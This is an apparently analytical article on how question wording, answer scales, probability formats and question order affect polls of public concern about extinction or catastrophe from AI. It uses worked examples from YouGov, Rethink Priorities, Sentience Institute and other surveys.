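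Acquiescence can also distort comparisons between groups, though the evidence on this is less settled. Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as researchers had believed since 1960. But the survey company had entered the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, an error Hill and Roberts (2025) acknowledged in a correction. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed and postgraduates acquiesced most. The reversed pattern also appeared in the new Lucid survey, but not in the Bovitz survey. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had presumably invented their degrees.

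### Experiments with item-specific questions

An item-specific question has no statement to agree with, so it should avoid acquiescence altogether. Saris and colleagues ran four experiments in the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples in many countries, to test whether such questions also produce better answers. People answered three questions on a subject twice, about an hour apart, and the researchers randomly assigned the format they saw the second time.

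The researchers then used a statistical model to split the variation in the answers into differences of opinion, people's habits with a particular format (acquiescence is one) and random error. Reliability is the share of the variation that is not random error. Validity is the share of that remainder which comes from opinion and not from habit. Multiplying them gives what the researchers call quality, the share of all the variation that reflects what people think. For a five-point agree-disagree item about immigration, for example, reliability averaged 0.74 and validity 0.65, so quality was about

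0.74 × 0.65 = 0.48.

Less than half of the variation in those answers came from opinions about immigration. The table gives the range of average quality across the questions in each experiment.

| Subject | Countries | Item-specific scale | Agree-disagree or true-false scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually" in the statement, 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
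| Respondent's own job | 10 | 0.80 with 4 points, 0.76–0.82 with 11 | 0.58–0.64 with 4 points, from "not at all true" to "very true" |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.85–0.89 when asked first, 0.76–0.77 when repeated | 0.48–0.51 with 5 points, 0.44–0.47 with 7 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 with 11 points | 0.44–0.47 with 5 points, 0.27–0.35 with 7, 0.21–0.32 with 11 |

The first row leaves out a question on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its item-specific version scored only 0.21 and one of its agree-disagree versions scored 0.48, perhaps because patients can't know the answer.

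These are large differences, but some of the advantage comes from the study's design. The item-specific question about how many immigrants to allow scored about 0.1 lower when people answered it a second time, late in the interview, where they also answered the agree-disagree items. The fairest comparison is therefore 0.76 against roughly 0.50. The questions also differed slightly in meaning. The item-specific question asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the agree-disagree item asked whether it should allow *more*. Someone who favours "many" and thinks the country already admits that number could consistently disagree with "more". The model's estimate of how people habitually respond to each format may include some of this difference in meaning.

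Earlier comparisons were much more mixed. According to Saris and colleagues, three studies had found higher validity for item-specific questions and three had found trends in the other direction, often without a test of statistical significance. The debate continued after the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, adopted item-specific options for some of its questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) compared the validity and reliability of the two formats again, and its title suggests that they found the worry about acquiescence overblown.

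Quality measures how well the answers to an item separate people with different opinions, so it only partly indicates whether a poll's single reported percentage is accurate. A high-quality item can still give a percentage that is several points too high, and a low-quality one can give the right percentage if its errors happen to cancel out.

### Agreeing with the CAIS statement and supporting it

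Rewording the scale does not remove acquiescence if the statement stays one-sided. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how much they agreed with the CAIS statement and how much they supported it. It randomised the order of the two questions and whether the answer options ran from positive to negative or the reverse. Its estimates for all American adults were as follows.

| Answer scale | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
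|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

The share of positive answers is almost identical on the two scales. The share who "oppose" is four points lower than the share who "disagree", and the neutral share is six points higher on the support scale. This may be because people can think a statement is mistaken without opposing what it proposes. Someone who finds the comparison with nuclear war overblown might disagree with the statement but not mind others working on the problem, and so choose the neutral answer about support.

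The true difference between the formats could be larger than these figures, because everyone answered both questions in one short survey and people may have matched their second answer to their first. Saris and colleagues cite research finding that respondents need at least 20 minutes of other questions to forget their earlier answers.

A person who goes along with any statement will agree with it on one scale and support it on the other, so acquiescence raises both percentages. The close match between 59% and 58% therefore doesn't show that acquiescence had little effect. Randomising the direction of the options doesn't help, because someone who wants to agree can find the word "agree" at either end.

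To measure acquiescence, Rethink Priorities would have had to show some respondents the opposite statement, that reducing the risk should *not* be a global priority. Suppose again that 10% of people agree with any statement. The 59% who agreed with the original statement would then include that 10% and another 49% who meant it. The 49% would have disagreed with the opposite statement, but the 10% would have agreed with it, as would the 26% who rejected the original, bringing total agreement to 36%. Without acquiescence, 59% would have disagreed with the opposite statement and 26% would have agreed. The published figures are equally consistent with both cases.

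### A six-point item on extinction

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, that used a scale with no neutral option. Between May and July 2023, the Institute asked 1,099 American adults to judge the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The options were "strongly agree", "agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", followed by "no opinion". The paper reports that 47.9% agreed.

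This figure is very high for so strong a statement. It is more than double the 22% in Rethink Priorities' April survey who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. The Sentience Institute set no time limit, which should explain part of the gap, and the two surveys used different samples. Several features of the answer scale could also have raised the figure.

**The midpoint.** With no neutral option, undecided people had to lean one way or choose "no opinion". In Rethink Priorities' survey, 12% of respondents were neutral about the CAIS statement. Without a neutral option, agreement could have been anywhere from 59% to 71%, or about 67% if the neutral respondents had divided in the same proportions as everyone else. Removing a midpoint normally raises the shares on both sides, so it makes the public look more decided than it is.

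*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), an earlier report on the survey, states that the agreement percentages exclude people who had no opinion. The 47.9% is therefore not a share of all participants, although the later paper describes it that way. If 10% had no opinion, for example, the share of all participants who agreed would be 0.90 × 47.9%, or about 43%.

Many people may choose such an option when a question is hard. In Hill and Roberts's Lucid survey, "not sure" made up about 45% of the answers from people with a high school education or less, compared with 32% of the answers from postgraduates. Offering the option lowers the share agreeing, as long as the pollster keeps those people in the denominator. Cruz and colleagues offered "not sure" to a random part of their sample to test whether it also reduces acquiescence by giving uncertain people an alternative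 to agreeing. On the Bovitz panel, the wording of the statement instead had its strongest effect when "not sure" was available.

The number of answer options can change the share of people who agree. The 47.9% who agreed include everyone who chose "somewhat agree", some of whom might have chosen "disagree" if the only options had been "agree" and "disagree". On scales with a midpoint, adding points makes the middle option narrower. If opinions were spread evenly and each option covered an equal range of them, 20% of people would choose the midpoint on a five-point scale, 14% on a seven-point scale and 9% on an 11-point scale. The share agreeing would rise from 40% to 43% and then 45%, with no change in anyone's opinion.

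Adding points to an agree-disagree scale does not seem to improve the answers. In the European experiments, five-point scales had higher quality than longer ones, and Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* also concludes that extra categories brought no improvement.

**Labels.** The five-point scales in those experiments had a label on every point, however, while the longer agree-disagree scales had labels only at the two ends, so the lower quality may be due to the missing labels rather than the extra points. When the middle points have no labels, the pollster also has to decide which answers count as agreement. A respondent who picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 might not have picked it if its label had included the word "agree". The Sentience Institute labelled all six of its points, so everyone in the 47.9% chose an answer containing that word.

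The Sentience Institute numbered its options from 1 for "strongly agree" to 6 for "strongly disagree". If some people take the first answer that seems acceptable, this order favours agreement. For example, if 6% of respondents always picked the first option, this order would put all 6% on the agreeing side, while Rethink Priorities' random order would put about 3% on each side.

### Balanced pairs and balanced choices

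The Sentience Institute asked about two opposite statements on regulation: "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". It did not ask about the opposite of its extinction statement. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71% agreed with the first regulation statement and 37% with the second. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would be very unlikely to add up to 108%.

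Hill and Roberts propose correcting for acquiescence in such pairs by averaging the support that each version implies. The first version implies 71% support and the second 63% (100% − 37%), so the corrected estimate is 67%. This method assumes that acquiescence is equally strong for both versions. If acquiescence also added four points to the extinction item, the 47.9% would fall to about 44%, but the true effect there could easily be larger or smaller.

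There are other signs of acquiescence in the survey. While 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Those figures add up to 105%, so some people probably agreed with both. A few of them may expect humans to cause extinction deliberately with AI they control, but others were perhaps agreeing regardless of what the statements said. The survey's attention check would not have caught them, because it asked people to choose "Agree", which someone who agrees with everything would have done anyway.

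Balanced pairs also have drawbacks. People make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement, and in the European experiment on doctors, statements with "rarely" produced much worse answers than those with "usually". If a pollster combines each person's answers to both versions into one score, people who agree with everything score in the middle of the scale, though there is no reason to think their opinions belong there. Saris and colleagues therefore prefer item-specific questions to balanced sets of statements.

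Cruz and colleagues recommend putting both sides into a single question, as the American National Election Study did in 2020. Its respondents saw two opposing statements, chose the one they thought more likely to be true, and then rated their confidence. The extinction item could become:

> Some people think that AI will probably cause human extinction. Other people think that it probably will not. Which is closer to your own view?

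The pollster would randomise which view comes first, offer "not sure" as a third answer and include it in the published results. Respondents who chose a side would then rate their confidence. This format has no "agree" option for agreeable people to choose by default, and people who think extinction is certain no longer have a reason to pick the same answer as those who think it is impossible.

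## Asking about concern, likelihood or a percentage chance

Pollsters who don't ask about agreement usually ask how concerned people are about an AI catastrophe, how likely they think it is, or what percentage chance they would give it. The answers are not interchangeable, though news reports often treat them that way. Someone can be very concerned about something they think improbable, and can call the same chance "somewhat likely" in one poll and "unlikely" in another.

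### Concern

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities criticised the wording in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), because people could have been reporting how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some combination.

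A person's level of concern can differ a great deal from their estimate of the likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% may still answer "not very concerned" because they expect it to happen long after their own death or see nothing they can do about it. Respondents also face some pressure to sound concerned, since answering "not at all concerned" about human extinction can seem callous.

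A single question about concern combines probability and severity into one number. A pollster can separate them by asking two questions, as GovAI did in its 2018 survey (questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B*). It asked 573 people how likely AI was to cause widespread harm within ten years, and then how large the negative impact would be if it did. Twenty-eight percent put the likelihood at 60% or more, and 35% expected the impact to be severe or catastrophic.

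In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or society. According to AI Impacts, 27% answered "not at all", 44% "only a little bit", 21% "a fair amount" and 8% more than that. The question covered every kind of harm, from job losses to extinction, but only 29% worried at least a fair amount. Most of YouGov's 46% were probably concerned when asked about the subject but did not worry about it much in their daily lives.

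People are also much more likely to worry about extinction from AI than to expect it. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes a British poll by Public First. Respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at 9%, and about half were very or somewhat worried about it. These results are compatible because a 9% chance of everyone dying is worth worrying about, but the level of worry does not mean that half of respondents expect extinction.

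### Likelihood in words

Asking how likely an outcome is takes its severity out of the question, but the answers are still ambiguous. When YouGov asked about likelihood, 17% thought AI was "very likely" to cause extinction and 27% "somewhat likely", according to Elsey and Moss. The total, 44%, is close to the 46% who were concerned. The word "concerned" may have inflated the result very little, or "somewhat likely" may be vague enough to attract the same people.

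GovAI avoided this problem by printing a range of probabilities next to each verbal answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same seven ranges with different labels to survey the audience of a book talk at Harvard University. The last column below shows how GovAI's respondents answered about harm from AI (another 9% did not know).

| Range | GovAI's label | Kestin and Soares's label | GovAI's result |
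|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely or impossible | 11% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | Unlikely | 16% |
| 20–40% | Somewhat unlikely | Possible but unlikely | 16% |
| 40–60% | Equally likely as unlikely | Roughly a coin flip | 19% |
| 60–80% | Somewhat likely | More likely than not | 12% |
| 80–95% | Likely | Very likely | 8% |
| Over 95% | Very likely | Near certain | 8% |

Even with printed ranges, "very likely" means 80–95% in one survey and over 95% in the other. Without them, the meaning depends on which other answers are available. A 15% chance of catastrophe is "unlikely" on GovAI's scale. On AIPI's scale, the only option below "somewhat likely" was "not at all likely", so someone who put the chance at 15% would probably choose "somewhat likely" and be counted among the 86% who believed that AI could cause a catastrophe.

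Rethink Priorities' April scale did give such people an option, "only slightly likely". That may partly explain why 22% of its respondents thought extinction at least "moderately likely" within 50 years, half of YouGov's 44%. The lack of a time limit in YouGov's question may be another reason.

### Two polls by Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities reports that in April 66% of the public thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". It doesn't give the time horizon there, but the figure most likely comes from the ten-year question. For the next 50 years, 22% chose "moderately likely" or higher, so if the 66% belonged to that question, at most 12% could have chosen "only slightly likely", which would be an odd dip in the middle of the scale. If it belongs to the ten-year question, up to 25% could have chosen "only slightly likely".

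In June the organisation asked a new sample for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A separate model estimated that 13% would answer exactly zero.

A journalist could use these results to write that the public sees a one in four chance of extinction, or that the typical American sees hardly any. An invented sample of 100 people shows how all three summaries can be correct.

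| Answer | People | Running total | Answer × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 1% | 18 | 31 | 18 |
| 5% | 9 | 40 | 45 |
| 10% | 8 | 48 | 80 |
| 15% | 5 | 53 | 75 |
| 30% | 16 | 69 | 480 |
| 50% | 16 | 85 | 800 |
| 75% | 15 | 100 | 1,125 |

The most common answer is 1%, which 18 people gave. The median is the answer in the middle when everyone is lined up from lowest to highest, and the 50th and 51st people both answered 15%. The mean is the sum of the last column divided by 100:

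2,623 / 100 = 26.2%.

The 31 people who answered 50% or 75% contribute 1,925 of the 2,623 points, almost three quarters of the mean. Only the 16 people who answered 30% gave an answer within ten points of the mean. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean may mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution. When it cited the June result a year later in a report on a British survey, it gave the median and the most common answer but not the mean.

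The April and June results do not strictly contradict each other. If 66% thought extinction "not at all likely" within ten years and half the public gave it a chance of 15% or more by 2100, at least 16% must have held both views (66 + 50 − 100). These people may have expected the danger to come later. A change in public opinion is a less plausible explanation, because Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in both polls and the share worrying no more than a little fell only from 72% to 68%.

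The April question about the next 50 years is closer to the June one, and here the percentages do look high compared with the verbal answers. Suppose that the invented sample had answered the April question, and that the 22 people with the highest percentages chose "moderately likely" or more. All 22 would have given a percentage of at least 50%. The 16 people who answered 30% would then have to call extinction "only slightly likely" or "not at all likely", which is a strange way to describe a chance of nearly one in three. The June question's longer period, which runs 27 years further to 2100, may explain some of the difference. The June respondents had also judged the CAIS statement in the same survey, which could have made extinction seem more plausible. But people may well simply give higher numbers than their verbal answers imply.

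### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

The way people enter a percentage also affects which one they give. AI Impacts found this in 2024 while testing whether its arguments about AI risk persuaded ordinary Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" poll of around 570 people in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Respondents first gave the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. Some typed their probabilities into a text box, some used a slider and some pressed a button showing a range, such as 5–25%.

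The mean probability was 24% and the median 11%, both slightly lower than in Rethink Priorities' June poll, even though the outcome also included disempowerment and had no deadline. The buttons may be part of the reason, because people who used them gave substantially lower starting answers than those who didn't. Nathan Young, who ran the poll with a colleague, suggests that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable.

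Some of the difference could also come from turning ranges into numbers. When AI Impacts calculated how far people had moved, it treated each range as something like its geometric mean. For 5–25% that is

√(5 × 25) = 11.2%,

while the midpoint is 15%. If AI Impacts converted the starting answers in the same way, the median of 11% may be partly a product of the conversion. Few people would type 11% into a box.

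In the main round, 20% of people raised their probability after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise, excluding a control argument, was 1.3 points, which is small enough that chance may explain it. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, which AI Impacts attributes to the difficulty of hitting the same number twice if you don't remember it. Buttons should have registered fewer changes than the text box, because a change within one button's range, such as from 6% to 24% on the 5–25% button, doesn't show up. Yet people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, which makes it doubtful that many of them had a stable number in mind.

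AI Impacts introduced its control argument, like the others, as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but the argument said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the ratings hardly distinguished the control from the arguments about catastrophe. Changes in people's probabilities distinguished them slightly better, since the control was third from last at raising those probabilities. Individual answers could be baffling. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to 0%.

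Probabilities rose overall in the rounds of the poll without counterarguments, but the direction reversed when people saw counterarguments under each argument. Of these 40 people, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the published list, shows what such counterarguments look like. One argument is that people who gain much more power through AI may choose outcomes that others consider catastrophic, and one objection to it is that this applies to anything that empowers humans. The list gives no replies to the objections, so a reader finishes on a reason for doubt. The comparison is between rounds of the poll and one side of it is tiny, but it is a further reason not to treat a respondent's percentage as a settled belief.

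### What a list of ranges suggests

Most people have never worked out a probability of human extinction. When a pollster offers them a list of ranges, they can reasonably assume that it covers the usual answers, with typical ones somewhere in the middle. Someone who thinks the risk is small but real may then choose the option whose position seems to express that, such as the second lowest. That option is 1–5% on AI Impacts' buttons and 5–20% on GovAI's scale, and it would be 20–40% on a scale of five equal ranges. The midpoints are 3%, 12.5% and 30%, so pollsters could record a tenfold difference between people with the same vague opinion.

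The answer options probably affected the results of Public First's American poll of March 2023. It asked about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years and offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest. The median answer was 1%, according to AI Impacts. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities asked about a somewhat shorter period without listing options and got a median of 15%. The samples differed, and debate about extinction grew that spring, but neither seems enough to explain a median 15 times as high.

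Offering a list of options can also lead people to give higher answers. In March 2026, the Harvard audience's median answer before the talk was 40–60%, the middle of seven options. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers wrote in their own numbers and gave a median of 5%. The format is only one of several possible explanations for the difference. The 89 audience members had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

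Ranges can also make small changes look large. After the talk, the median answer moved up one range, to 60–80%, which is a jump from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of the audience stayed in the same range.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect of format when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. Its 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, including a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to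 complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

The institute changed two things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples. Both probably contributed. People tend to see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most values are well above 1%, and odds in lotteries. The examples also made it easy to think in millions. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and expected experts and trained forecasters to be less susceptible to it. The general public does not seem to have had either 2% or 1 in 30 million in mind before being asked.

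### Round numbers, means and thresholds

People who can give any percentage mostly give round ones. They may answer 10% to mean "not very likely" and 25% to mean "quite possible", without having considered 8% or 23%. People also use 50% to mean that they have no idea, as in the everyday expression "fifty-fifty". Psychologists call the resulting excess of 50% answers the fifty-fifty blip.

GovAI's results suggest that some people choose the middle of a probability scale whatever the subject, even when they can answer "I don't know". The survey asked about 15 global risks, and for each one between 16% and 25% of people chose the 40–60% range. The share choosing "very likely" varied much more, from 6% for harm from synthetic biology to 26% for natural disasters. If the middle answers all reflected considered judgements, we would expect them to vary more from risk to risk.

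When most people consider a risk small, answers of 50% from people who have no idea raise the mean. If the 16 people who answered 50% in the invented sample had no idea and the pollster leaves them out, the mean falls from 26% to 22%, the median falls from 15% to 10%, and the share who see a chance above 10% falls from 52% to 43%. A headline that most people see more than a one in ten chance of extinction would be true only because the sample included people with no opinion.

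Another weakness of that threshold is that 10% is itself a popular round answer. In the full invented sample, 52% gave a chance *above* 10%, but 60% gave a chance of *at least* 10%. Nobody could calculate either share from AI Impacts' buttons, because 10% falls inside the range 5–25%. A threshold between the popular answers, such as 12%, would avoid the problem with round answers, though it makes a less attractive headline.

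Even without a surplus of answers at 50%, vague answers push a low mean upwards, because nobody can answer below zero. Someone who leans towards 5% but is very unsure could easily say 30%, but cannot err as far in the other direction. The limit of 100% has the reverse effect on a high mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this in a survey that asked the public for the probability that AI systems have subjective experience, or will have it by a given date.

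| Date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 5% | 16% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 36% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 58% |

The mean is more than three times the median when the median is low, but slightly below it when the median is high. In the same survey, some respondents gave a probability for a set date, while others gave a year for a set probability. The forecasts did not differ significantly between the two versions.

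The limit at zero may also explain a puzzling result in Rethink Priorities' April poll. To check whether people were hiding their real views, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what share of the public thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The mean guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. People might have been more willing to attribute a belief that sounds unhinged to others than to admit to it, but the mean would probably have been too high even if everyone had answered honestly, because a guess about a share as low as 9% can be too high by much more than it can be too low. The median guess, 13%, was considerably closer.

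## Question order, supplied arguments and competing threats

Answers to a question about AI also depend on what surrounds the question. Respondents may still be thinking about ideas from earlier questions when they reach the one on extinction. An introduction can give them reasons they would not have thought of, and questions about other dangers give them something to compare AI with. A pollster can change any of this without changing the wording of the question reported in the headline.

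### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

The YouGov poll in which 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race had only three questions. YouGov first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. It then asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, and told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The third question was about extinction. Of the 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

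After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It wanted to avoid steering people towards a negative view of AI, or making them take for granted that AI could end humanity. It made these changes:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions.
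- It began with the end of humanity from any cause, asking how likely this was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about it.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity and offered "impossible" as an answer. Only people who did not choose that answer then had to say how concerned they were.
- It asked about eight other possible causes of extinction.

The results hardly changed. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. Another 10% thought it impossible for AI to end the human race.

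This is reassuring, but YouGov made several changes at once, and some may have cancelled each other out. Removing the warning about "profound risks" should have lowered concern, if it had any effect, while opening with a series of questions about the end of humanity could have raised it. The "impossible" option probably made little difference to the total, because most people who chose it would otherwise have answered "not at all concerned", and YouGov kept them in the denominator. Without them the figure would be 46/90, or 51%. Only a split-sample experiment could have separated these effects.

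YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on a single day that November, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. If the warning about "profound risks" in the original poll had inflated concern by ten or fifteen points, the later polls probably would not have come so close to its result.

The nine threats in the second poll ranked as follows.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
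|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI ranked fifth among possible causes of human extinction when YouGov asked how concerned people were about each, but seventh when it asked how likely each was. An act of God ranked higher by likelihood than by concern. Sixty-two percent thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 20 points more than were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers don't see God ending the world as something to worry about.

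The other threats are a useful baseline for the figure on AI. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Respondents evidently find it easy to say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any disaster a pollster mentions. Subtracting the 25% for aliens from the 46% for AI would be wrong, since some people may sincerely worry about aliens, but a poll that asks only about AI gives readers no way to notice how easily respondents express concern.

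The baseline also helps interpret differences between groups. Much of the age gap in concern about AI may reflect attitudes to extinction in general rather than technology. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as people of 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%), but the two groups differed just as much on human extinction in general (62% against 29%), and by about as much on asteroids and aliens. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age.

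### More concern about AI than about extinction

The second poll also produced a logically odd result. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That is three points lower than the share concerned about AI causing it, but the share concerned about extinction from any cause should be at least as high as the share concerned about one cause.

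The gap for nuclear weapons is 23 points, which is more puzzling than a gap of three. At least 23% of respondents were therefore concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending.

YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A specific story is easier to picture, and people seem to take that ease as a sign that the story is likely. Respondents have nothing to picture when asked only about "the end of the human race", but naming "AI" or "nuclear weapons" suggests how it might happen.

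The label fits only loosely, because the fallacy is about probability and YouGov asked about concern. Someone might calmly accept that humanity will end one day but be alarmed by nuclear weapons, because people built them and could get rid of them. The answers about likelihood fit better. In those, 51% of Americans thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end it. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because another 19% were unsure about the next thousand years and the question about nuclear weapons may have had no time limit. But few people can have been thinking of a nuclear war more than a thousand years away.

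A similar pattern appears with "a technology", a category broader than AI but narrower than all causes of extinction. In a separate YouGov survey about technology, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when YouGov named AI in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. AI is a technology, so naming it should not raise the figure. The groups are not identical and opinion may have changed between the surveys, but concern was higher when the question named AI, as in 2023.

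A pollster could test this by randomly assigning people to be asked about extinction in general either before or after the list of causes. If those asked afterwards were more concerned, this would be good evidence that the named causes had brought the concern to mind.

### Reasons supplied with the question

YouGov ran a split-sample experiment on the pause question in its second poll, using three introductions. One gave no arguments. Another used the original wording, which mentioned the 1,000 technology leaders and the "profound risks" they cited. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that offered "enormous social and economic benefits".

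| Introduction | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Supporters' argument only | 61% | 19% |
| Arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". But with only about 333 people per version, YouGov could easily have missed an effect of several points.

The order of the questions may also have weakened the experiment. Before asking about a pause, YouGov asked everyone several questions about whether AI would end the human race, which is the strongest argument for a pause. Even the people who were shown no arguments had therefore just considered it, so the letter's mention of "profound risks" can't have added much. A fairer test would have put the pause question first.

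The first poll had also used the original wording, and 69% supported a pause while 13% opposed it. Support for the same wording was eight points lower in the second poll, a drop twice the largest difference between the three wordings. YouGov points out that the first poll took place soon after the open letter, while the letter was in the news. The preceding question, about AI overtaking human intelligence, may also have contributed.

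On 21 April, Rethink Priorities tested a more neutral introduction, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. In that poll, 51% were in favour, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Among people who took a side, 67% were in favour (51/76), compared with 75% for YouGov's version with both arguments (60/80). Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support. That may be right, but the two organisations also used different panels, and a neutral option could have attracted more lukewarm supporters than lukewarm opponents.

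Even a short description of AI might act as an argument. Rethink Priorities asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 48% expected more good while 31% expected more harm. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had asked a similar question, and only 9% expected more good while 41% expected more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities wondered whether this wording made people imagine something hostile.

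An experiment published three years later casts some doubt on that explanation. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions about it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 Americans through the online platform Prolific and gave each a packet of seven or eight pages to read. Two packets were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube. One packet on each technology described it in human terms and the other did not. For instance, one version mentioned how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other had "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

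Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether its effect on society is positive. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815. To find the effect of the language, they subtracted the other group's average change from the average change in the group that read the human-like version.

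They judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the language had an effect and that it had none. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including the one on losing control of AI. The result for the remaining measure, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. People who read that AI "thinks" held much the same views afterwards as people who read about mechanisms.

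The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if their views had shifted than if they had not. They also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result on losing control of AI, the measure closest to the statements used in polls on catastrophic risk, was inconclusive. That measure may have been too noisy. For both control and safety testing, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading and did not shuffle them, so a change in opinion is hard to distinguish from a difference between the statements.

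Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, a pollster should worry more about a sentence listing the dangers of AI than about a verb like "think". But their participants all read several pages of other material along with the human-like phrases. Monmouth's phrase was most of what respondents learned about AI from the poll, so it could have influenced them more.

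### AI on its own, on a list and unprompted

The largest differences appear when respondents weigh AI against other threats. The table shows the results for three causes of extinction under four ways of asking.

| How respondents answered | Nuclear war or weapons | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern about each cause (US, April 2023) | 66% | 53% | 46% |
| Picked up to three likely causes from a list (US, August 2025) | 55% | 26% | 16% |
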